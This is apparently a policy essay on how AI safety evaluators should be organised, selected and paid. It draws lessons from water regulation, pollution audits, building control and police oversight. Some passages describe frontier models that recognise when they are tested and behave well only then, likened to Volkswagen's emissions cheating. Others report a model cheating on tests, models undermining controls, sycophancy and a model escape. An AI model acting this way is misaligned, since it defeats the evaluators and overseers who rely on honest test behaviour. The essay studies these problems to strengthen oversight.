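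Berry's evidence that more districts are associated with higher taxes is therefore fairly strong, but he left open whether residents are worse off. If cities keep taxes too low to compete for businesses, the extra districts might bring spending closer to what people want. Some of the extra tax money might also pay for better services, which Berry didn't measure.

The extra money doesn't seem to go mainly on staff. Christopher Goodman's *How a type of local government you may have never heard of* (LSE, 2019) compared counties from 1972 to 2012. Having many special districts per city in a county, rather than few, was associated with only about 1 per cent more local government employees. Goodman couldn't say where the rest of the money went. Goodman and Carroll's *Special districts cover services over large areas, but there is still duplication* (2023) used nearly 50 years of data and found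 that districts covering a large area often replaced county spending, but that governments often still duplicated services.

If extra districts raise spending, abolishing some should lower it. St.Clair (2025) tested this in *The Fiscal Consequences of Special District Consolidation*, using a 2000 California law that made it easier to merge local governments. The study compared California with a weighted combination of other states that had followed a similar path before the law. The law reduced the number of special districts by more than 30 per cent, but total local spending didn't change, because the remaining districts spent more.

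This counts against the idea that mergers save money, but it is weaker evidence against Berry's theory. Many of the Californian mergers involved services such as fire protection. In Sonoma County, for example, four fire bodies merged into one in 2019, and three more joined later. Merging neighbouring fire districts reduces the number of districts in the county, but each household probably had one fire district both before and after. Berry's theory is about the number of bodies taxing the same household, which may not have changed much.

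This distinction also helps explain why other researchers reached the opposite conclusion. *Local Government Structure and Performance* (Boyne, 1992) reviewed American studies and found that fragmentation was associated with lower spending. Neighbouring towns compete for residents, but a school district and a fire district covering the same house do not. *Beyond Borders* cites a review by Goodman whose results depended heavily on how researchers measured fragmentation.

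For AI, Berry's argument applies more to specialists than to duplicate testers. A library district and a fire district share taxpayers, but neither checks the other's work. Similarly, a biology evaluator and a deception evaluator might both draw on one industry levy, or on the time of the same engineers. Each would want another week with the model, and neither would bear the full burden. A single body could limit their total demands without controlling what they report. Berry's *Imperfect Union* supports this idea, since counties with strong party organisations, which could coordinate the different governments, largely avoided the overspending.

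### Keeping enough evaluators to compare

Until SpaceX built its own rockets, the US Defense Department had little way of knowing that it was paying too much for launches. According to Acquisition Talk, it had been paying more than $400 million per launch, and SpaceX showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million. A second provider can help a buyer judge the first, even if the buyer never uses the second.

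Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, turned this idea into a method for regulating monopolies. A water company that can charge customers whatever it spends has little reason to save money. Under Shleifer's method, the regulator sets each company's price according to the costs of similar companies. Suppose it costs three companies £100, £110 and £130 a year to supply a household, and each may charge the average cost of the other two:

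| Company's own cost | Price it may charge | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| £100 | £120 | £20 profit |
| £110 | £115 | £5 profit |
| £130 | £105 | £25 loss |

A company's own costs don't affect its price, so it keeps every pound it saves. Shleifer showed that each company then has the right incentive to cut costs, even though they don't compete for customers. If the companies work in different conditions, such as hilly and flat country, the regulator can adjust for the differences it can observe.

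The method needs several separate companies. In England and Wales, Schedule 4ZA of the Water Industry Act 1991 therefore requires the Competition and Markets Authority to consider whether a merger of water companies would harm the regulator's ability to compare companies. According to an official note, *Duty of CMA to refer mergers of relevant undertakers*, the authority previously had to refer every merger involving a company with a turnover of £10 million or more for a full investigation.

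Since the Water Act 2014, the authority has been able to clear a merger earlier if it is unlikely to harm comparisons or if benefits to customers outweigh the harm, according to Ofwat, the economic regulator for water. Oxera's *Water mergers* adds that Ofwat must publish its criteria and the weight it gives to each, and that Britain has had a similar system for energy companies since 2023.

One regulator can oversee several companies. In January 2026 the British government announced plans for a single water regulator that would take on the work of Ofwat and three other bodies (Slaughter and May, 2026).

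A government could apply the merger test to AI evaluators. If only three evaluators can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and two of them merge, the government has only one other evaluator to compare the merged one with. Losing one of twenty evaluators that test safeguards would matter much less. As with water companies, the merger might still be worthwhile if the merged evaluator were good enough to make up for the lost comparison.

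Counting how many planted faults evaluators find would be a better way to compare them than cost per test, which favors easy tests. Even so, three evaluators with the same weakness would all look equally good.

### What joint and repeated model tests have found

The British and American institutes began testing models together in 2024, with an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They published scores from each institute's tests but no list of which institute had found which flaw. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much the second institute added, or use capture-recapture to estimate how many flaws both missed.

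In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results that August. Anthropic found that all the models it tested from either company, except OpenAI's o3, flattered users or agreed with them too readily to some degree. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused far more of the factual questions in one test than o3 and another OpenAI reasoning model, which made more mistakes.

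These exchanges show that a second tester can bring useful new tests, but not how many flaws the developer had missed, because neither company published a full list of the flaws it already knew about. The testers were also rivals, which gave them reason both to look hard for flaws and to make the other company look bad.

Evaluators can give very different impressions of the same model without contradicting each other. Someone who read only AISI's results from Zero Energy might have thought that GPT-6 Astra could break into almost anything. But the model failed most of the hard challenges in Irregular's evaluation, and someone who read only those results might have underestimated it. The two evaluators used different tasks, so neither was correcting the other's mistake.

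Two evaluators really disagree only if they get different results from the same test on the same version of a model, with the same software around it and the same limits on time and spending. Otherwise any of these could explain the difference, as the software did in Booz Allen's tests.

A reviewer can also give a second opinion without running new tests. Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026 because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* It confirmed part of the claim, finding that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but cast doubt on another part because the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The review cost far less than a new cyber range, but a reviewer who relies on public evidence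 can't discover a danger that nobody has tested for.

None of this shows how often a second evaluator finds a serious flaw that the first one missed. The case for overlap in AI still rests mainly on the arithmetic, which depends on how many blind spots evaluators share.

### Blind spots that evaluators share

Evaluators share some blind spots because they use the same tests. OpenAI found parts of several standard tests in GPT-4's training data (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*). Ten evaluators who used those tests would all get inflated scores, and their agreement would make the scores look more trustworthy.

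The developer can also cause evaluators to miss the same flaws. If it gives every evaluator the same four days with the same early version, they will all miss a flaw that takes a week to find or that appears only in the final version. Evaluators may also use the same AI model to grade answers, and its mistakes would then appear in all their results. Many learned their methods at the same few companies and may have the same ideas about what a dangerous model looks like.

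Models that recognise tests could be the most serious problem. Gasser and colleagues report direct evidence that frontier models can tell that they are being evaluated and for what purpose. A model might then behave well during the test and differently afterwards. If it recognises a feature that most tests share, such as an obviously invented company, it could mislead every evaluator at once. This increases *s* in the formula for missed flaws, and no number of similar evaluators can bring the result below *s*.

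Gasser and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran during them. A second laboratory that repeated the official test would have got the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University noticed the difference because they measured the exhaust while driving on ordinary roads.

Gasser and colleagues also argue that models adapt to tests without anyone telling them to, because developers train them to score well. This argument is most convincing for public tests and those that developers use in training. A model can't learn the answers to a test that its developer has never seen, although it may still recognise that it is being tested.

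They recommend using several evaluators with different incentives, and having each test expire on a set date unless someone shows that it still works. Different incentives protect against evaluators who don't want to find problems. They are less useful against models that recognize when they are being tested, because a public institute and a private firm with opposite incentives might both use the same artificial office network.

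Different methods would help more. One evaluator could set the model tasks, another could examine its internal workings, and a third could study records of how people use it. An outside team could check whether these methods share a weakness by training a model to hide a dangerous skill whenever it recognises a test, then giving that model to all three evaluators. If all three passed the model, the government would know that adding a fourth evaluator using one of these methods was pointless.

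Evaluators who all run the same test are likely to miss the same flaws. They may find more if each invents its own methods, but their results would then be hard to compare. Each could spend part of its time on a common test and the rest searching however it liked. A body such as the AI Evaluator Forum could define what counts as a flaw and how to report it without prescribing how to look for one.

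Monitoring AI models already in use is the closest equivalent to measuring a car's exhaust on the road. According to Gasser and colleagues, a NIST report in March 2026 found that monitoring after release was much less developed than testing before it. Ordinary use might expose a model that behaves well only in tests, but for a danger such as help with a biological weapon, the first report could come too late.

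## Do evaluators grow lenient when the evaluated choose them?

An evaluator with good methods may still stop looking for flaws too early, or describe one gently, if a harsh report could lose it the next contract. This risk matters little to the argument for small police forces, because the people those forces serve want the work done well.

### Residents who shop for a town

Charles Tiebout, who co-wrote the 1961 essay on metropolitan government, described the mechanism in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Families choose where to live partly by comparing what each town offers with what it charges in tax. A town with slow or dishonest police will lose residents, or fill its houses only at lower prices, so its officials have a reason to improve the police. Residents gain nothing by choosing a bad force, because they are the ones who need its help after a burglary.

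This works only if residents know what they are getting. Lyons, Lowery and DeHoog examined that in *The Politics of Dissatisfaction* (1992). They matched five neighbourhoods in Louisville's divided county with five similar ones under Lexington's merged government, and asked residents which services their local government provided. People with a small government of their own were no better informed than the others. They often credited it with services that the county or another body provided.

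The questions were harder in Louisville. Where one government provides almost everything, a resident who answers "yes" to every item will mostly be right. But the difficulty is also a drawback of having many governments, because people need to know which government does what before they can complain to the right office.

Teske, Schneider and colleagues (1993) replied in *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro Theory*. They accepted that most residents know little about local services, but argued that a few well-informed ones are enough to make towns compete. Most shoppers don't compare milk prices, but a shop that overcharges will lose those who do, and everyone else benefits when it cuts the price. In a survey of more than 500 households, they found that recent movers, especially the better-off, knew more than long-settled residents. Towns want to attract such people, so they have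 a reason to compete.

The survey shows that some movers are informed. It is weaker evidence that towns respond to these movers, or that any response helps everybody. Newcomers with children, for example, may study the schools closely but never ask how the police treat teenagers on the other side of town.

### When the inspected party is the customer

A developer choosing an evaluator is in a different position from a family choosing a town. The developer benefits immediately from a favourable report, through sales and an easier launch, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a danger the evaluator missed. It also knows the evaluators well, having worked with several of them. If a few informed customers can influence what a market offers, developers can influence what evaluators offer, and they may not want what the public wants.

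A simple comparison shows when leniency pays. Let *V* be what a year's work for a developer is worth to the evaluator, and *d* the amount by which a harsh report lowers the chance of being hired again. Let *q* be the chance that somebody exposes a lenient report, and *L* what the exposure would cost. An evaluator that cared only about money would be lenient if:

d × V > q × L

Suppose the work is worth $2 million and a harsh report lowers the chance of renewal by 40 percentage points. Harshness then costs the evaluator $0.8 million on average. If being exposed as lenient would cost $10 million and has a 5 per cent chance of happening, leniency costs $0.5 million on average, so the evaluator does better by being lenient. More competitors strengthen this incentive by raising *d*, because the developer can hire someone else.

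Competition could also make evaluators stricter. If hospitals and banks trusted only strict evaluators, developers would gain by hiring them, and a reputation for strictness would bring evaluators more business. But this requires buyers who can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. For rare catastrophes they mostly can't, because nearly every evaluator's record looks clean, which also keeps *q* low.

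Some evaluators accept no money from developers but can still depend on them for access to their models, so *V* need not be a fee.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when inspected parties stop choosing their inspectors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Large polluting plants there had to choose and pay a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Many plants paid less than a proper audit would have cost, which suggests they were buying a certificate rather than an accurate measurement.

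Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the rest, they made these changes:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' measurements, without telling the auditors in advance which ones.
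4. In the second year, auditors whose readings agreed better with the repeat measurements earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particles in the air. The independent measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly on plants that had not chosen them, which is strong evidence that incentives mattered more than the auditors' characters. The plants also cut pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. In 2015 the regulator made random assignment part of its ordinary rules.

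The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also depended on engineers being able to measure the same chimney a few weeks later and get a comparable reading. A second team can likewise rerun an AI test on a saved copy of a model, but many of the most important judgements, such as whether a developer's monitoring would catch a deceptive model, can't be checked by repeating a single measurement.

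### Garages that test their customers' cars

Drivers in New York State choose which private garage tests their car's emissions. The state limits the price of a test, so garages have little room to compete on price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars. These garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

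This evidence is observational, and places with many garages may differ from places with few. But garages lost customers after failing cars, as we would expect if drivers were shopping for leniency. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (Hubbard, 2002) found a similar pattern in California, where drivers were about 30 per cent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it.

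Garage owners can learn that leniency keeps customers even if nobody bribes them or asks them for a pass. If 60 of every 100 drivers come back after a pass and 46 after a fail, which is roughly the ratio in California, strict garages will gradually lose business to lenient ones.

The drivers breathe the same air as everyone else, but each driver's own car makes almost no difference to it, and failing the test is expensive. A developer would suffer more if its own model caused a disaster, but that loss is unlikely, while the gains from making the sale and keeping the launch date are certain.

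### Building control and the Grenfell Tower fire

In June 2017, fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and 72 people died. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in combustible cladding. Since the 1980s, English law had let builders choose whether the local council or a private firm, known as an approved inspector, checked that their work met the building regulations.

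The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) concluded that approved inspectors had a commercial interest in winning and keeping customers that conflicted with their duty to the public. It found a similar conflict in councils because they competed with the inspectors for the same work. It recommended that an independent panel consider whether anyone with a commercial interest should do building control, and whether a national authority should take it over.

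A public body, the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea, checked the work at Grenfell, so public ownership doesn't guarantee strictness, particularly when the public body has to attract applicants. But the surveyor responsible was handling as many as 130 projects at a time, and a monopoly with too few staff could have missed the same cladding. We can't tell from the fire alone whether competition or overwork mattered more.

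The Inquiry's evidence on product certificates is closer to the case of AI evaluation. Manufacturers paid the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, to assess building products, and builders relied on the certificates without seeing the tests behind them. The Inquiry found that the board had failed to reconcile its need to keep customers with the rigour that users of its certificates expected. Those users were not party to the contract, just as a hospital that buys an AI model is not party to the contract between the developer and the evaluator.

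Builders of tall residential buildings can no longer choose their building control authority. A national Building Safety Regulator has filled that role by law since October 2023.

### English forensic science after 2012

In the forensic science market in England and Wales, police forces choose the laboratory, but they are investigating a suspect rather than being inspected themselves. They mainly want results that are quick, cheap and usable in court, so the danger is cut-price work, or work that favours the prosecution.

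Until March 2012 the government owned the largest laboratory, the Forensic Science Service. It was losing about £2 million a month when ministers decided to close it. Private laboratories then competed for police contracts, while forces brought more of the work in-house. *Forensic Science and the Criminal Justice System* (House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, 2019) reported that spending in the market had fallen from about £120 million in 2008 to £50–55 million a decade later.

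Several failures followed. In 2017 police announced that staff at a Manchester laboratory, Randox Testing Services, might have manipulated drug test data. This put more than 10,000 criminal cases in doubt, many of them about drug-driving, and courts later overturned some convictions. Another supplier, Key Forensic Services, collapsed in January 2018, and police forces had to fund the work on its current cases.

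Competition for contracts may have encouraged laboratories to cut corners, but these events don't prove it. There is no otherwise similar country that kept its central laboratory to compare with, and the suspected manipulation at Randox concerned individual scientists. The national laboratory had also made serious mistakes. After ten-year-old Damilola Taylor was killed in 2000, its scientists missed bloodstains on clothing that a private laboratory found when it re-examined the items. Two brothers were convicted in 2006.

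The market also lacked an enforceable quality standard for most of this period. When England gave up its main public provider, the Forensic Science Regulator could publish a code of practice but had no legal power to make the private laboratories follow it. An Act of 2021 granted that power, but the statutory code did not take effect until October 2023.

In its January 2026 White Paper, the Home Office plans to organise forensic services nationally through the proposed National Police Service. This could relieve price pressure on laboratories and give them steadier work. But it would not make them more independent of the police, who would own them as well as being their customer. Defendants would still need access to a laboratory outside that service.

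### What METR agreed with Anthropic

The AI arrangements of 2026 resemble those of the Gujarat plants before the experiment in that the developer chooses its evaluator, but they differ in who pays. Anthropic chose METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR accepted no payment for its assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR also refuses donations from AI companies and their staff. According to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR's money comes from individuals, charities and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

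Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR would publish its results. It also set out what the company looks for in an evaluator, including expertise and having no equity in the company. Anthropic has given six METR staff members laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian report, quotes the terms on publication. Anthropic can't veto a report, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

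These terms are better than the earlier ones. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have blocked their METR review or cut any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, but they had worked only from the company's internal report, so they had less to reveal.

Deeper access brought heavier redactions. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of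 the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing secrets that could help its competitors.

Those secrets may well be valuable to competitors. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with 1.3 or three times also plausible. But outsiders can't examine much of the evidence behind that estimate, so they have to trust METR's judgement. Because METR could disclose that the redactions mattered, readers at least know how much they are relying on that judgement.

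METR has also published findings that the companies it evaluates may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software, and OpenAI chose METR again in November.

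These examples count against the idea that any evaluator a developer chooses will go easy on it. They are weaker evidence about the next evaluator, which may be more eager for work. METR warned in June that the public should not treat its evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review was only for confidentiality, and METR did not change any conclusions because of the review.

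Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can take away METR's access at any time. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a shared centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

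A rule against friendships would be difficult in a field of a few hundred specialists. The evaluator's dependence on the company for access is a more serious problem. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't end an examiner's access because it dislikes a report. Although METR doesn't need Anthropic's money, it needs Anthropic's permission to do this kind of work.

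### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the work of its four assessors on 16 November. OpenAI selected them all, though each negotiated its own work:

- **Apollo Research** is placing six people inside the company for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors.
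- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks reviewing the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish findings.

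Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes unusually detailed terms. Transluce accepts no fee, and OpenAI supplies the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve individual staff and may check them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

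OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above the company's managers could act on a hidden danger. But the public might not learn about it, and a model that stays inside the company could still do harm, as the escape and the attack on Hugging Face showed.

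Apollo's agreement addresses the risk that redactions will soften bad news. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's statement that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

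That condition protects the company against gossip and misunderstandings, but a worried employee is often the first sign of a problem that the records don't show. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages.

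Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. A delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that anybody could copy, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a model is too dangerous to release, if the delay lasts until after the launch.

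Money could still affect these relationships even where no fee is paid. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign, but a sale at that price would be worth far more to an evaluator's owners than any audit fee. A rule on conflicts of interest should therefore cover offers to buy the evaluator as well as payments to it.

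### The Accord and two bills in Congress

The table sets the external auditor promised under the White House Accord beside the two agreements with the clearest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Auditor under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | The company |
| Who pays | Outside donors and governments; Anthropic supplies equipment and model use | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing and workspace | The company that hires the auditor |
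| Who may redact | Anthropic, in preset categories | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information | Depends on the contract |
| Who may publish | METR, with no veto | Transluce, but nothing on internal-only models | Depends on the contract |

The Accord therefore leaves the two most important powers, choosing and paying the auditor, with the audited company. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has presented its four agreements as a way of meeting its Accord commitments. Another company could sign a much weaker contract with an unknown auditor and make the same statement.

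Two Senate proposals would change this to very different degrees. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy. A developer that released an advanced model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The testers would answer to the department, so a developer could not replace them or withhold their fee. Because some of the testing would be classified, the government would control much of what the public learned.

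The VET AI Act, from Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors and an advisory committee recommend qualifications for them. Better guidelines would make it harder for an unqualified firm to pass as an expert, but a developer could still choose the most agreeable qualified assessor, pay it and negotiate what it could publish.

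### Drawing evaluators by lot

Under random assignment, a lottery decides who evaluates a model next year. A harsh report this year then can't reduce the evaluator's chance of getting that contract, so *d* falls to zero.

The lottery has to assign evaluators without letting developers veto them. Suppose three evaluators are qualified to test for biological risks, and each of six developers may reject one of them. If all six reject the strictest, it will never get any work, and the other two will see that strictness loses business. Developers can have legitimate reasons to object to an evaluator, such as a security problem or shares in a competitor. A third party, rather than the developer, could judge those objections. OpenAI, by contrast, has the power to approve Transluce's staff itself.

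Frequent draws are expensive, because every new evaluator has to learn how the developer works. If the lottery picks one of three evaluators every year, a developer will deal with an average of 2.1 different ones over three years:

3 × [1 − (2/3)³] ≈ 2.1

Learning about the company would take roughly twice as much work as it would with one evaluator throughout, and more people would know its secrets. Drawing one evaluator by lot for a three-year term would avoid most of these problems and still prevent the developer from choosing its evaluator.

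Gujarat also had many auditors who could do much the same job. AI evaluators are more specialised, and it would be pointless for a lottery to assign Goodfire to test for biological weapons. A lottery needs at least two or three candidates for each kind of test, so it works best for testing safeguards, which several evaluators can do, and worst for tests that need the most important skills, which few evaluators have.

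### Paying from a common fund

Under a pooled scheme, developers would pay into a fund that pays the evaluators. If the six companies in the Accord equally split the British institute's £66 million a year, each would owe £11 million. That is a small sum for companies of their size, and if the payment were a compulsory levy, no company could gain an advantage over its competitors by refusing to pay.

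A fund breaks the link between a particular report and a particular payment only if the developer doesn't also choose the evaluator. If it does, an evaluator that loses the client still loses the work. A fixed fee also gives a lazy evaluator no reason to work harder. Gujarat dealt with that by repeating some measurements and paying more for accuracy, and an AI fund could use planted faults in the same way. In the earlier example, if such checks raised the chance of exposure from 5 to 20 per cent, the expected cost of leniency would rise from $0.5 million to $2 million, which is more than the evaluator would gain from it.

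A fund would change little for METR and Transluce, which take no fee from the companies they assess. They depend on those companies for access, so they would gain more from a legal right to keep it until their work is finished. A developer could still remove an evaluator for leaking a secret, but would have to justify the removal to a regulator or a court.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Financial auditing relies partly on rotation. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change their audit firm after ten years, though member states may allow extensions. In the United States, the firm may stay, but its lead partner must step aside after five years.

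Factory audits provide some evidence for rotating individual evaluators. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Short, Toffel and Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers to international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had inspected the factory before, and when the factory, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit. Part of the first result could be real improvement, because a factory that fixes its problems should have fewer violations on a return visit, but that doesn't explain why auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

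An AI evaluator could rotate its staff and keep its knowledge of the developer, which would cost much less than replacing the whole organisation. But with rotation alone, the developer would still choose the next evaluator. Every evaluator nearing the end of its term would know that other developers were watching how strict it had been.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods stop evaluators from going easy on a company they are about to join, but long ones would keep scarce specialists out of useful work. Barring 20 people for a year would remove a tenth of a workforce of 200 for that year.

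Some tests may be too sensitive to leave to any private evaluator. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe and the information was sensitive, though the comparison did not measure which division of the work is best. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments take a direct part in safety-critical tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and leave black-box tests and most audits of company practices to private firms under public oversight. They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff, several times as many as the British institute had at the start of 2026.

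Private firms would still need someone to run the lottery, hold the fund and decide who is qualified to enter. If a regulator did all three, developers could no longer punish a strict evaluator by taking their business elsewhere, but the regulator could do so by removing it from the list of qualified firms.

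## What happens when the central body fails or is captured

A regulator that could remove a strict evaluator from its list would itself need oversight. American police reformers faced a similar problem, because they wanted to give more power to fewer forces and still keep them honest.

### Who investigates a corrupt police force

The reformers expected larger police forces to be less corrupt. City police had long done favours for politicians and businesses, and the reformers blamed this on officers' being too close to particular residents. They wanted trained career officers whom politicians couldn't easily sack, a single chain of command, and review boards inside the department.

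Ostrom argued the opposite in 1976, pointing out that some of the worst graft had come to light in some of the largest and most professional forces. If there is only one police agency, whoever receives a report of corruption may be involved in the corruption, and then nothing happens. Having several agencies makes an early investigation more likely, because somebody can call in another one.

Ostrom gave no figures for this, but in 1974 she had collected research on large police forces. In New York, the Knapp Commission, an official inquiry, had found extensive corruption at every level of the department, which had a 400-page rulebook and strict supervision. In one study, 55 per cent of patrolmen with two years' experience agreed that, for his own good, an officer should never deviate from the rules. Ostrom thought this discipline had, if anything, helped the corruption last by keeping outside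 investigators away. People who tried to expose the corruption faced repeated threats of punishment.

The sociologist Albert Reiss sent observers to ride with officers in Boston, Chicago and Washington. They saw about one officer in five break the criminal law, for example by taking money from a business or a suspect. About four in ten broke serious rules, such as those against sleeping on duty or falsifying reports. The officers did this with an observer present, so the true rates may have been higher.

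These findings are strong evidence against the idea that large professional forces are honest. They don't show that small forces are more honest, because Reiss had no small forces to compare. Large cities may also offer more bribes. Ostrom described how banning something many adults want, such as gambling, drives out cautious sellers and leaves large profits for the rest, who can then afford to pay the police. Officers in a quiet suburb might be honest mainly because nobody there needs to bribe them.

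Small police forces can go wrong too. Ferguson is a city of about 21,000 people in St. Louis County, where Ostrom's group had done its most complex survey. In 2015 the US Justice Department's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* concluded that city officials had pushed the police and the local court to raise money through fines. The city collected $1.38 million in fines and fees in 2010, an eighth of its general revenue, and budgeted for $3.09 million in 2015, nearly a quarter.

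The county's dozens of other police forces did not stop this. They had no authority over Ferguson, and some of their towns also relied on fines. The Justice Department could investigate because it had the legal power and took no share of the fines, but it did so only after an officer killed a teenager, Michael Brown, and protests made the city famous.

So Ostrom's argument depends less on the number of agencies than on whether at least one has authority over the others' conduct and nothing to gain from it. Fifty small police forces may have no such watchdog, even though a single large force can have one.

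Her 1974 proposals would provide one on purpose. Independent agencies would audit a random sample of police contacts with the public and challenge departments whose reports turned out to be false. People could also complain to an independent agency, which would publish the number of complaints, its findings and what the police had changed as a result.

The same arrangement would suit a central AI institute. An outside team could rerun a random sample of the institute's tests, and employees who thought a manager had softened a report could complain to someone who didn't work for that manager. The auditors would also need to check that the institute kept publishing, since many American cities stopped reporting crime after disbanding their police.

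### Police Scotland's savings

On 1 April 2013, Scotland merged its eight regional police forces and two national support bodies into Police Scotland and a new Scottish Police Authority to oversee it. The merger involved more than 24,000 people, about 17,500 of them police officers. Auditors thought the launch had gone well and front-line services had continued throughout, according to Johnstone (2013), in *Scots police merger 'faces challenging savings target'*. They were more worried about the target of saving a total of £1.1 billion by 2026, and Audit Scotland's *Police reform* called for urgent work on a financial strategy to reach it.

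The latest official assessment is Audit Scotland and HM Inspectorate of Constabulary in Scotland's *Best Value in policing* (2026). The police bodies estimate that they now spend £290 million a year less than the old structure would have cost. Four years at that rate would meet the savings target. The auditors call this reporting valid but did not assess whether the merger had been effective.

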